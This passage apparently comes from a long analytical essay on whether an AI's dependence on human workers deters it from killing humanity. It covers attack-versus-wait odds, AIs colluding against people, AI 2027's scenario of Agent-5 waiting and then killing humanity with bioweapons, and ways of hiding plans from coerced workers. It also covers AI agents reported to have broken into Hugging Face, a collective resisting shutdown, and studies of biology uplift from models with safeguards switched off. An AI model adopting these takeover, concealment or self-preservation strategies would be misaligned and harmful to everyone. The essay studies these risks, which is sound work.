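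Those odds are a guess, and people would choose the AIs that seemed most useful, which might include some only pretending to be helpful. But opposition from rivals could still lower *s* enough to matter. If rivals raised *d* from 0.3 to 0.95 and also cut *s* from 0.05 to 0.01, waiting would still be better, at 0.045 compared with 0.01.

AIs with different goals might also stop competing. In AI 2027, the leading American and Chinese systems agree to support each other against people despite their different goals, and later merge into a single successor. A commenter on *One does not simply replace the humans* thought it hopeless to build ten unfriendly AIs and expect their betrayals to cancel out. Competition between AIs protects people only while the AIs find it more useful to fight or expose each other than to make a deal.

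### When dependence would not deter an AI

An AI that cares only about finishing its current task doesn't care what happens afterwards. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the agents had mainly wanted to learn how an automated scorer would judge their work. An AI with a motive like that might ignore a threat to next year's electricity supply. It would also have less reason to kill everyone, so the larger danger would be a catastrophe it caused while pursuing something trivial.

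An AI with long-term goals might misjudge its chances. In the comments on *Can the AI afford to wait*, one participant expected some AIs to try to break out early, whether or not it was rational, and others to wait too long. Another agreed that some AIs would act recklessly, but expected any system with more than about a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity to reason quite well.

An intelligent and careful AI could still be badly wrong about whether it could run a civilisation without people, because nobody has ever done it and reasoning can only partly make up for the lack of evidence. If the AI overestimated its ability to kill people, the attack would fail and people would be warned. If it could kill everyone but overestimated its ability to rebuild, it would kill everyone and later die itself.

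A mistaken attack also becomes more likely as more AIs become able to attack, because one misjudgement would be enough. Suppose twenty AIs could each kill everyone, and each independently has a 5% chance of overrating its prospects so badly that it attacks. The chance that at least one attacks is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%. Copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes, so a million copies should not count as a million separate chances.

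Some AIs might not care whether they survive. AI Impacts acknowledges that people sometimes commit murder-suicide and that an AI that chose to do so would still be a problem. *One does not simply replace the humans* describes the worst case as an AI that wants everyone dead and doesn't want to survive, and suggests that it would need only one nuclear weapon. That is much too pessimistic, since RAND found that humanity would probably survive the use of every nuclear weapon in the world. The post itself adds that pockets of people might remain and that the AI would want to stay around to check that it had succeeded.

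An AI's indifference to its own survival is less dangerous than it first seems. If it wanted every person dead, it would still need to survive until it had killed those left after its first attack. Dependence on people would restrain it until it had enough robots and spare parts to last that long. It would not need to be able to survive without people indefinitely.

In AI 2027, individual copies of Agent-4 don't mind being shut down, because that happens constantly in ordinary research, but the collective tries to preserve itself and expand its influence, much as organisations do. A copy might therefore sacrifice itself for a group that plans decades ahead. Testing whether one copy resists shutdown would tell us little about how patient the group is.

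People could also die without any AI choosing to kill them. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". By the time machine industry crowded people out, though, AIs would no longer depend on them. In principle, AIs running different parts of the economy might together cause some slow and irreversible change earlier, while they still needed people, without any of them comparing *s* with (1 − *d*)*q*. Dependence deters an AI only if it sees that what it is doing would lead to the loss of the people it needs.

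### Keeping some people alive to work

An AI might also kill or subdue most people and keep the ones it needed, an option the argument so far has left out. Humanity would not be extinct while those workers lived, but the survivors might never regain control, and the AI could kill them once robots had learned their jobs.

This is why Cotra thinks it matters whether AIs need millions of workers or only thousands. On Planned Obsolescence, she writes that AIs might become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what the AIs need, perhaps in secret.

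An AI's chance of keeping its plan secret depends strongly on how many people it needs. Suppose the workers know the plan and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is about 90% with 1,000 workers, 37% with 10,000, and 1 in 22,000 with 100,000. An AI that needed millions of people would have to hide its plan from nearly all of them, or be strong enough to succeed even if the plan were exposed.

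Sparing the workers it needed would also make it harder for the AI to kill everyone else. A cause of death that spread by itself would kill essential electricians along with everyone else, so the AI would have to shelter its workers beforehand. It could gather 1,000 people at one well-stocked site under some pretext. But Cotra and Lee disagreed about whether so few could ever be enough, and Lee's estimate of tens of millions would make sheltering them almost impossible. If the number were 40 million, the AI would have to spare about one person in 200, scattered across the world. Those workers would need food, medicine and replacements when they grew old, which would require still more people.

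Workers the AI kept alive would have power over it as well. If it needed 1,000 people and had exactly 1,000, each could shut part of it down by refusing to work, and the AI could not kill anyone without harming itself. With 3,000, it could punish a few and carry on. After a massacre, the survivors would also know what they were serving and what would probably happen to them once robots could replace them. An AI might get much more work out of people who had not yet learned its intentions, which is a reason to keep society intact for longer.

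Lee's doubts are convincing if the AI wants to run something like a modern economy. But an AI that only wanted to keep a few data centres going while it built more robots would need far fewer people, because it could use existing stocks and abandon most of the mines and telephone lines. The answer to Cotra's question about numbers therefore depends on how much the AI needs to keep running, and for how long.

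AI Impacts's reply about persuasion is strong if an AI needs the cooperation of tens of millions of people in every region, but it becomes weaker as that number falls. If a few thousand interchangeable workers could do the remaining jobs under an AI's direction, the AI would need only a small, chosen group, which AI Impacts thinks is much easier to persuade.

### Robots before extinction

AI 2027's "race" ending, the darker of its two conclusions, follows the logic of waiting almost exactly. Late in 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt an open coup, but people could probably still "pull the plug". It chooses to work through ordinary politics and lobbying until nobody wants to stop it. The order of events is:

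1. In 2028, the United States and China set up special economic zones where AI plans the work. People who have lost their jobs move there for very high pay, and Agent-5 directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses as they build its factories.
2. By the end of that year, the zones are making a million new robots a month.
3. In 2029, the American and Chinese AIs merge under cover of a peace treaty. People realise that they are obsolete, although a few niche industries still trade with the robot economy.
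4. The merged AI waits longer than people would expect, because it can make success more certain by gathering more power.
5. In mid-2030, when people's land has become an obstacle to further growth, it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

The workers in the zones take well-paid jobs building factories that seem to serve their own country, so Agent-5 doesn't have to enslave them or persuade them perfectly. AI 2027 says its story would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. If so, an AI would need less skill at persuasion to obtain human labour than AI Impacts supposes.

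Extinction may come too early in the scenario, though. If robot production doubled every year from a million a month at the end of 2028, the zones would make about 32 million more robots by mid-2030. Lee thinks that replacing people would take between 100 million and a billion robots. AI 2027 assumes faster growth, since the zones can trade with the human economy, and it also assumes that superintelligent AIs have designed the robots. If an AI waited until it had as many robots as Lee thinks necessary, extinction would come later, but events could still happen in the same order.

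In this story, dependence delays extinction without preserving human control. The authors say December 2027 was probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future. Almost everyone is still alive two and a half years later, and for much of that time their lives seem to be improving. People could use the delay only if they recognised the danger before they lost the ability to respond. The authors say they are not particularly attached to this version of events, and compare predicting such an AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The story shows that the sequence is coherent, but not that it is likely.

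*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* gives a similar sequence for a world without superintelligence. An AI first gains control of one country with human help and rules through human puppets. It then builds robots that can build more robots, and only afterwards attacks the rest of humanity. The post leaves aside why an AI would want to do this, and notes that an AI could instead rule by enslaving people, without killing them or building robots.

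In that account, the AI is most vulnerable while it is building its robotic industry, which must grow to roughly the size of the whole world economy. Other countries might bomb the industry if they found out about it, and other AIs could take control elsewhere in the meantime. Hiding an industry of that size seems close to impossible, so the plan would have a high *d*. In AI 2027, people welcome the factories and compete to build them, which avoids much of this difficulty. That route seems more plausible because it requires much less secrecy.

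Cotra writes that a near-term model trying to take over the world would be taking steps to become more self-sufficient, and she suggests watching for them. Secret data centres or unexplained orders for robots would be useful warnings. But if governments and companies were already automating power stations and chip factories as fast as they could, an AI preparing to outlive people could do much of its preparation by helping with that work.

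## Narrow systems and destruction directed by people

Dependence on people restrains an AI only if the AI cares about its own future and understands what keeps it running. A narrow system, one competent in a single domain or a few, may do neither. Suppose the data centre beside the solar farm runs a program that predicts how molecules behave, and somebody could use its predictions to do enormous harm. Nothing in the program represents technicians, electricity or its own future, so the prospect of a power cut can't change what it predicts.

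People can also supply what a narrow system lacks, such as a motive, skills like raising money or handling equipment, and inventions, whether their own or other people's. The system would not have extinction capability by itself, but a group of people using it might. The quantity to measure is then *uplift*, the added ability that an AI system gives a person to do something harmful. If the group could have done the same harm without the system, the uplift is zero.

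The deterrence argument then applies to the users instead. Rulers, executives and soldiers mostly want to live, and they depend on farmers and doctors as much as anyone else. This restrains them, but people have started wars that ruined their own countries because they misjudged how they would go, and some attackers expect to die.

### Who intends the killing

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, classify possible disasters by who, if anyone, means to kill. They define *omnicide* as an event that kills all or almost all humans. That is a weaker condition than extinction, since "almost all" could leave millions alive. They tell one story for each of five categories:

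- Nobody intends it. Robots take over production and politics, farmland gives way to solar panels, and most people starve.
- States intend it. Automated armies respond to each other's attacks until a border conflict becomes a world war.
- Institutions intend it. A robotics company fighting its own government releases a biological weapon, after preparing a vaccine for its staff.
- Individuals intend it. Small groups who want humanity to end rehearse their attacks in simulated worlds until the plans work.
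- AI intends it. Two AI systems win a war with human allies, build an economy that needs no people, and then use the living world, including the survivors, as raw material.

The stories are meant as answers to people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone, so they are not evidence that the events in them are likely. The categories cover every case, and Critch and Tsimerman put each case in the first category that fits so that none overlap. The last category therefore contains only disasters that no human intended.

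They also count a disaster as intended if somebody meant to kill only some of the people who died, much as the law can treat a gunman who hits a bystander as a murderer. By this rule, the war between states is "intentional" even though neither side wanted to destroy humanity. In the five stories, only the small groups of individuals set out to kill everybody. RAND's team, which thought extinction implausible unless someone was deliberately seeking it, would presumably doubt that most of the others would cause it.

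The stories also give less support than one might expect to the idea that killing everyone comes before replacing them. In three of the five, machines can mine, manufacture and build more machines before most people die. In the war between states, they have made substantial progress towards this. Only the individuals who use simulated worlds might kill everyone while AI still relied on people for its upkeep. However, their simulations can expose only the problems that the makers thought to include, and nobody has good data on where the last survivors of a global attack would hide.

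We can know who meant to kill without knowing whether an AI had to invent anything or whether the killing could reach everyone. The table covers those two questions for four kinds of disaster, described only in general terms.

| Kind of disaster | Who supplies the motive | Who supplies the invention | Does extinction take follow-up? | What runs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated military decisions escalate a war | States, which want to win or to deter an attack | People, before the war | Yes | Weapons, until power or ammunition runs out |
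| A product spreads by itself and nobody can recall it | Possibly nobody | Whoever first makes it, perhaps with AI's help | Not if it reaches everyone | The product |
| A capable but short-sighted agent does lasting damage | The agent's current task | Earlier inventors or the agent | Yes, unless the damage is irreversible and reaches everyone | The agent, until its site fails |
| People misuse a specialised scientific tool | The people using it | The people, the tool or both | Usually, and people would have to do it | Probably nothing |

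### A war that machines escalate

In Critch and Tsimerman's war story, fleets of drones guard the borders, and fixed rules determine when they fire back. Leaders tighten the rules to look tough in negotiations. A small incursion then sets off an excessive response that crosses one of the other side's limits. Any leader who tries to stop the escalation looks weak at home.

The drones don't have to invent anything, and each may do exactly what its designers intended. The danger comes from how two sets of rules interact. Suppose every attack triggers a counterattack *r* times as large. If *r* is 0.9, the attacks shrink and together add up to ten times the first. If *r* is 1.2, they grow, and the 38th counterattack is about 1,000 times as large as the first attack. Machines that replied every minute would reach that point in 38 minutes, while people who took a day over each reply would need more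 than five weeks and could change their minds on any of those days.

People have interrupted such a process before. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system registered sunlight on clouds as American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and reported it as one. An automated rule for launching on a warning would have treated the signal as real.

But escalation stops when the weapons run out, and RAND thought that humanity would probably survive the use of every nuclear weapon in the world. Neither state would have a reason to send its remaining drones after islanders who had taken no part in the war. The drones would also soon run out of power and spare parts, unless machines were already running the factories. Kahn's Doomsday Machine would avoid these problems by killing everyone at once, but as far as anyone knows, no country has built one. Uninventive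 machines could therefore plausibly help cause a catastrophe through automated escalation, but extinction is much less plausible.

### Products that nobody can recall

A product that copies itself can go on doing harm after its makers have lost control of it or died. In 1988, Robert Morris, an American graduate student, released a program that spread from computer to computer far faster than he had expected and disabled thousands of them. It did this without devising any new methods after its release. Administrators stopped it by disconnecting and repairing their machines. A program of this kind also needs electricity, so it could not by itself find and kill survivors after the power failed.

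A living thing does not depend on the grid. *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (World Health Organization, 2026) describes a hypothetical example called *mirror life*. Many of the molecules in living things come in only one of two forms, which are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Mirror life would consist of organisms made entirely from the opposite forms. Nobody has reported a mirror organism that can reproduce, and the ability to make one is probably at least a decade away.

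In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. According to WHO, the main concern is that immune systems and natural predators might fail to control mirror bacteria, which could then behave like an invasive species and cause irreversible ecological damage. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*, a briefing for American legislators, warns of lethal infections in a large fraction of plant and animal species.

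Ordinary evolution could not produce such an organism, because it would have to reverse too many molecules at once. Somebody would have to invent it, which could take a great deal of innovation. After that, it could spread by copying itself, as ordinary bacteria do, without understanding or inventing anything. Evolution might later improve it, but it could spread without those improvements, and it would keep spreading even if all its inventors were dead.

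The warning led to several calls for restraint. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, participants at a 2025 biotechnology conference signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The British research funder UKRI only added the subject to its guidance on research that people might misuse, and Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, was disappointed that no immediate moratorium followed. In March 2026, the UN's scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, according to BBC Science Focus.

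Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that governments have a better chance of preventing mirror bacteria than they had with nuclear weapons, which already existed and gave countries an advantage by the time experts warned about them. Mirror bacteria don't exist, and they appear to have few benefits that would tempt anyone to make them.

This example shows that something can spread without innovating, but not that it would kill every person. A large fraction of species might not include humans, and an organism that took years to spread would give people time to protect themselves. AI also plays no part in WHO's account. It could conceivably make the invention happen sooner, and would then have contributed to the outcome without taking any part in what followed.

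### Agents that do not look ahead

An AI agent may be capable in many fields and still have goals that end with its current task, as seems to have been true of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. An agent whose task ends in an hour loses nothing by damaging a power grid it would need to run tomorrow.

Short-sightedness is a matter of degree. In the earlier example, an AI has a 5% chance of lasting success if it attacks now and a 63% chance if it waits. If the wait is ten years and each year of delay halves the value the AI places on success, waiting is worth only as much to it as a 0.06% chance of success today (0.63 / 2<sup>10</sup>), compared with 5% for attacking now. Impatience alone could therefore lead the AI to attack, even if it were intelligent and judged its prospects correctly.

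Such an agent is badly suited to killing everyone, though. It would have no reason to spend years on follow-up, because its task would end long before then. It would cause extinction only if the damage it did along the way was irreversible and eventually reached everybody. Geoengineering is the only RAND scenario of that sort, and it requires organising heavy industry on a large scale, which an agent with an hour-long task would not normally do. Someone could keep giving it new tasks, but that person would then be supplying the long-term goal.

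A narrow system might not always be indifferent to its future. In the AI story from Critch and Tsimerman's taxonomy, a narrow program makes entertaining posts for social media. Its developers trained it to imitate people, and it has picked up something like the human desire to survive. It realises that people might switch it off, or die out and stop supplying its electricity, so it sets out to become more general. Cohen and Hutter drew nearly the opposite conclusion from this kind of training, because few people want everyone dead. Both accounts are speculative, but if the program did come to care about its survival, the deterrence argument would apply to it again.

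### Fewer accomplices

When people misuse a scientific tool, the tool matters because it replaces expertise or labour that they would otherwise have to find. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* sets out the general argument in five steps:

1. Until now, large projects have needed the labour of many people.
2. This has held back projects that most people would refuse to join, and especially those that people would try to stop if they found out.
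3. A project to end humanity is both.
4. AI will let large projects go ahead with very few people.
5. So AI will make such projects easier and one of them more likely to succeed.

The reply on the same page is that the argument identifies an effect but not its strength. Under some assumptions, the effect on secrecy is very large. If each person a plotter recruits has a 1 in 5 chance of reporting the plot, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.8<sup>30</sup>, or about 1 in 800, with thirty recruits and about 1 in 3 with five. If AI did the work of the other twenty-five, the plot would be about 265 times more likely to stay secret.

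A plot needs more than secrecy, however. Its chance of success is roughly the chance of staying secret multiplied by the chance that the plotters have a method that works, that they can carry it out, and that it reaches everyone. If no available method could kill the last few thousand people, making secrecy 265 times more likely would still leave the chance of success at zero. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had thousands of members, a lot of money and some trained scientists when it attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people. A shortage of willing labour was evidently not the main obstacle to its killing more.

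Accomplices also provide more than labour. An experienced colleague notices mistakes, while a beginner who relies on an AI instead may be unable to tell when its advice is wrong. An AI can also be a worse accomplice than a person if the company that runs it watches for dangerous requests and reports them. That protection disappears when people can run a capable model on their own computers with its safeguards removed. But investigators can use AI too, so detecting a plot may also take fewer people, as carrying one out may.

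The argument is strongest for work done on a computer, because today's AI can do that work itself. For other work, the plotters still need a person, so the argument depends on how much an AI can help someone unskilled do it.

### What beginners managed in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus, using a harmless stand-in for a dangerous virus. They worked alone and received safety training but no technical instruction. The team randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

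Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, which was the main outcome, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference that size. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, people with AI came to see it as less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

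With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked. So the trial is good evidence against a very large benefit from the models of mid-2025, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

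Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, and their reanalysis suggests that bad advice was part of the problem. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as getting one planning step right, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had gone on to use a plan that could have worked. Of those, 12 succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage might have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people, and they expect that new trials could find more uplift.

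The 41% is an upper estimate, because people who chose a workable plan may also have been better with their hands. The reanalysis still weakens the argument that the physical skill laboratory work requires will always protect us from beginners with chatbots. Better advice may not be enough to make someone a competent biologist, but many of the participants in 2025 never received good advice.

### Newer tests, mostly on paper

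AI helps beginners much more when the whole task can be done at a desk. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners answered about 5% of difficult biology questions correctly with the internet alone and over 17% with AI, roughly quadrupling their odds of a right answer. There was no real difference between the groups on one set of longer questions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. It adds that experts are more likely to gain speed and help with problems than fundamentally new abilities.

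Planning an attack is closer to the real concern than answering questions, but it still isn't carrying one out. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, asked non-experts to write plans involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Some had a model from the start, some had only public tools, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. Model-assisted plans sometimes contained instructions as good as an expert's, but the team confirmed a material improvement over public tools only in the radiological domain.

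That result shows why a frightening answer from a chatbot is weak evidence of uplift. Even expert-level instructions add little if the same person could have written an equally good plan with a search engine.

Reflection, an AI developer, tested whether its model Beam would give a beginner more help with a plan than Kimi K3, an existing model. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) reports that plans made with Beam scored lower, but the sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. The test also concerned a known biological threat, so it was closer to Anthropic's CB-1 threshold than to CB-2. A result like this might show that releasing one more model would make little difference, but not that the models already available are safe.

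Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial on the scale of Hong and colleagues' with models from 2026. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. Until results from such trials are available, the best physical evidence comes from models more than a year out of date, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case. Their participants also had a fully equipped laboratory. People acting in secret would have to set one up and obtain the materials. The trial left out these steps, which could make the real task much harder.

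### From catastrophe to extinction

All of these studies measure steps towards harms far smaller than extinction. The attacks in Gupta and colleagues' exercise had to be capable of causing at least 100 casualties. That is a sensible threshold for a company deciding whether to release a model, but 100 people are only about one in every 82 million people alive.

Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* estimated that a repeat of the trial showing that AI multiplied beginners' success by five would be associated with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. As a rough illustration, doubling the 2022 superforecasters' estimate for extinction from an engineered pandemic would raise it from 0.00016% a year to 0.00032%. The real increase could be larger if better tools also made each outbreak deadlier.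 It could also be smaller, and the forecasters' record on this subject is not encouraging. Before learning the trial's results, they had expected 27% of the AI group to complete the central tasks.

The main doubt about narrow systems is that they may make a catastrophe far more likely without making extinction much more likely. A misused tool can help people start a catastrophe, but it can't look for the communities that escaped. The attackers would have to do that themselves in a collapsing society, without the suppliers and power stations their equipment relied on. A group that released a disease might also be among its victims. In reply to a separate argument about the speed of technological change, AI Impacts notes that the burden of proof could be higher for something as implausible as the destruction of humanity than for smaller catastrophes. The same standard seems right for arguments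 about narrow systems.

However, tools that many people can use also allow many attempts. If each catastrophic attack had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in extinction, fifty attacks would carry a risk of about 5%. That assumes people would do nothing to prevent later attacks after seeing the first few, which is hard to believe. It also assumes that each attack would start from an undamaged world. If several came close together, the later ones would fall on people who had already lost hospitals, harvests and any organised way of responding, and each could be much more likely to end in extinction.

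## What survives each kind of extinction, and why it matters

An AI that killed everyone would also kill the technicians who maintain its data centres. Its robots might keep running on salvaged parts until they could make new chips, and after a few centuries machine industry might cover a continent. Or its cooling pumps might fail, and no computer on Earth would ever run again. The people who died would have lost just as much either way, but the difference affects how bad extinction would be beyond those deaths, and whether AI could explain why astronomers have found no other civilisations.

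### Bostrom's definition

In the best-known definition, from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), a risk is existential if its outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An *existential catastrophe* is that outcome.

If the machines stop too, no intelligent life is left, so the outcome meets the first half of the definition. If they carry on, their civilisation would be intelligent and would have originated on Earth, so the outcome meets that half only if machines do not count as life.

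The second half of the definition depends on what the potential is for. Capable machines would keep the potential to spread and build, but a future worth having would remain possible only if their own existence was worth something. Machines that could only apply known methods might lose both kinds of potential, since they would eventually meet a problem they couldn't solve. By this definition, an AI's inability to innovate could make the extinction it caused worse.

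Bostrom's next sentence describes an existential risk as one "where humankind as a whole is imperiled", which covers both outcomes. So two people who use the term can disagree about whether an AI that replaced humanity would have caused an existential catastrophe.

### A catastrophe of replacement

Matthew Barnett relies on this difference in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026). He is responding to the argument, from Bostrom's essay *Astronomical Waste*, that extinction would prevent more than 10<sup>23</sup> future lives, so even a tiny reduction in its probability is worth more than saving billions of people through faster technology.

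Barnett accepts this reasoning for an asteroid that killed everyone and stopped complex life from evolving again. But AI systems that destroyed humanity "would presumably continue to exist and function", and their civilisation could eventually colonise the cosmos. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement", an absolute disaster for the eight billion people alive today but not an astronomical one.

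If Barnett is right, delaying AI becomes an ordinary trade between lives. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. With eight billion people alive, a ten-point cut would save 800 million lives on average, probably far more than would be lost to a year of slower medical progress. A one-point cut would save only 80 million on average, and he thinks that nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die during the ten years.

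He also claims that virtually every proposed way for AI to cause extinction assumes an extraordinarily capable AI. But if the original argument is right, a less capable AI might kill everyone and leave no replacement for humanity.

Toby Tremlett replies in the comments that people might misuse AI to cause extinction, for example with biological weapons, before AI could copy itself or run without human help. The power stations would then fail, and "no humans means no AI". Tremlett thinks such weapons are unlikely to kill everyone, but thinks the possibility still calls for a lot of caution.

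Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, asked how likely this was and put the chance of human extinction over the next ten years at about 1 in 10 million. On Bostrom's numbers, even that chance means an expected loss of 10<sup>16</sup> lives, more than a million times the present population. So anyone who accepts Bostrom's reasoning can't answer Tremlett by pointing to a low probability. Barnett's distinction isn't an answer either, because an extinction that leaves no machines running has the same result as the asteroid.

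### Whether the successors would be worth anything

People who agree that an AI civilisation would survive can still disagree about whether its survival would make extinction any less bad.

For some, the value of a machine civilisation depends on whether the machines are conscious. If they felt nothing, they might build a magnificent civilisation with nobody there to enjoy it, which Bostrom has called "a Disneyland without children". Barnett thinks this worry assumes without justification that biological brains have something computers could never reproduce. Dylan Richardson replied that we have no good reason to be confident either way, and that AI minds might be much stranger than ours. For instance, they might have only brief experiences that begin and end with each task, in which case they might never build a civilisation.

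Others care about the successors' goals. Charlie Guthmann wrote that his values would not disappear when he died, and that he would prefer those 10<sup>23</sup> lives not to be "horrifically tortured". It would be better for the machines to stop if the successors were conscious and suffered, but if their lives went well, replacement would be a much smaller loss than an empty planet. Grilo suggested that people might be biased judges of this, since dinosaurs would presumably have objected to the extinction that made room for mammals.

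For anyone who cares only about *the people who die*, it makes no difference whether the machines are conscious or what goals they have. Eight billion people would lose their lives and whatever they hoped to see or leave to their children, and a thriving machine civilisation would compensate none of them.

Denkenberger, a commenter, thought Barnett had underestimated the stakes even if the AIs survived. A universe run by AIs might be better or worse than one run by people, but it would be very unlikely to be exactly as good, and over billions of years even a small difference would become enormous.

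Barnett answered that preventing a takeover now might only postpone the loss of human control. Humans would then gain only some extra time in charge of the Earth, and that time would be very short by astronomical standards. Denkenberger replied that this assumes people are certain to lose control eventually, and that even if the chance of losing it were 99.9999999%, the remaining chance of keeping it would still matter.

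The numbers support Denkenberger, if one accepts the method. Let a human future be worth 10<sup>23</sup> lives, let an AI future be worth *k* times as much, and let δ be the chance that preventing a takeover permanently changes which of them happens. The expected difference is

10<sup>23</sup> × δ × |1 − *k*|

This exceeds eight billion lives if δ|1 − *k*| is more than 8 × 10<sup>−14</sup>. If δ is one in a billion, the two futures need only differ in value by about 0.008%.

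Barnett's better defence is to reject the method. He argues that nobody can predict the effects of a policy over billions of years, when experts can't agree on what a housing policy will do in thirty years. If we can't tell whether *k* is above or below 1, the formula gives an enormous number without showing which future to prefer. This scepticism is less convincing when nothing survives. Predicting how an AI civilisation would turn out is extremely hard, but we can fairly safely predict that a planet with neither people nor working machines will have no civilisation for a very long time.

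### Why an expanding AI would be visible

The universe contains a vast number of stars, many of them billions of years older than the Sun, yet astronomers have seen no sign of a civilisation around any of them. *The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) lists nine steps from a suitable star system to a "colonization explosion", including the first cells, sexual reproduction and tool-using animals with big brains. Humanity is at the eighth. Since nothing visible has reached the ninth, at least one step must be extremely improbable. The Great Filter is whatever stops matter from becoming a civilisation "big and visible on astronomical scales" (Hanson, 2021, *Seeing ANYTHING other than huge-civ is bad news*).

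If the improbable step is behind us, perhaps at the origin of life, the absence of visible civilisations doesn't suggest that we are in danger, but if it is ahead, something usually stops civilisations like ours. In *Beware Future Filters* (2010), Hanson starts from more than 10<sup>20</sup> visible stars, none of which has produced an expanding civilisation. If a tenth of the filter, measured in powers of ten, lay ahead, our chance of getting through would be below 10<sup>−2</sup>, or 1%.

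A powerful AI that killed its makers and then spread would be a poor candidate for a filter ahead of us, because it would itself be an expanding civilisation. Hanson credits the researcher Katja Grace with noticing this, and writes that "we'd see the paperclips out there", alluding to a thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips. His remaining candidates include engineered pandemics, nuclear war, sudden extreme climate change and a totalitarian world that stops growing.

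Suppose that *N* civilisations in the part of the universe we can see had reached our stage, and that each had a 1 in 10 chance of producing an AI that expanded visibly. The chance that we would see no such AI would be 0.9<sup>*N*</sup>, which is about 35% for ten civilisations but about 1 in 38,000 for a hundred. Seeing none is therefore strong evidence against the idea that civilisations are both common and often produce AIs that expand.

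An AI that killed everyone and then broke down would leave nothing to see.

| What an AI does after killing its makers | Would it be visible from far away? | Could it explain the silence if it were common? |
|---|---|---|
| Expands between the stars | Probably | No |
| Survives but stays at home | Perhaps not | Yes, if it stays there |
| Stops running | No | Yes, unless intelligence evolves again |

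The last row has a condition because other animals might survive. Hanson asks whether a catastrophe would prevent other primates or mammals from evolving intelligence again. A filter made of failed AIs would have to stop every later species on the same planet too.

Commenters on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a forum post about "unfriendly" AI, suggested that a surviving AI might still be invisible if it expanded at almost the speed of light. At 99.9% of that speed, it would cross the 100,000 light years of our galaxy and arrive only about 100 years after its own light, so its victims would have little time to see it coming. But if such AIs were common, most civilisations that saw an empty sky would have arisen early, before the AIs had taken much of the universe, and it would be surprising that we arose so late.

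The other suggestion is that an AI might never expand, perhaps because its goals don't require more resources. One commenter added that the smallest industry that can make all its own parts might be too large to fit in a starship. If so, the problem of closure would confine a civilisation to places it could supply with spare parts.

### Garrett's filter

The radio astronomer Michael Garrett disagrees with Hanson and Grace. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposes that AI usually destroys civilisations before they can settle other planets. He uses the Drake equation, which estimates the number *N* of civilisations in our galaxy sending out radio signals:

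*N* = *R*\* × *f*<sub>p</sub> × *n*<sub>e</sub> × *f*<sub>l</sub> × *f*<sub>i</sub> × *f*<sub>t</sub> × *L*

The first three terms are the rate at which stars form, the share with planets and the number of suitable planets around each. Garrett takes their product to be about 0.1. The next three are the chances that life, then intelligence, then advanced technology arises, and he optimistically takes their product to be 0.1 too. *L* is how long a civilisation transmits. This gives *N* = 0.01*L*, so if AI ends civilisations after 100 to 200 years, only one or two are transmitting at any time. Surveys that cover small patches of sky would probably miss them.

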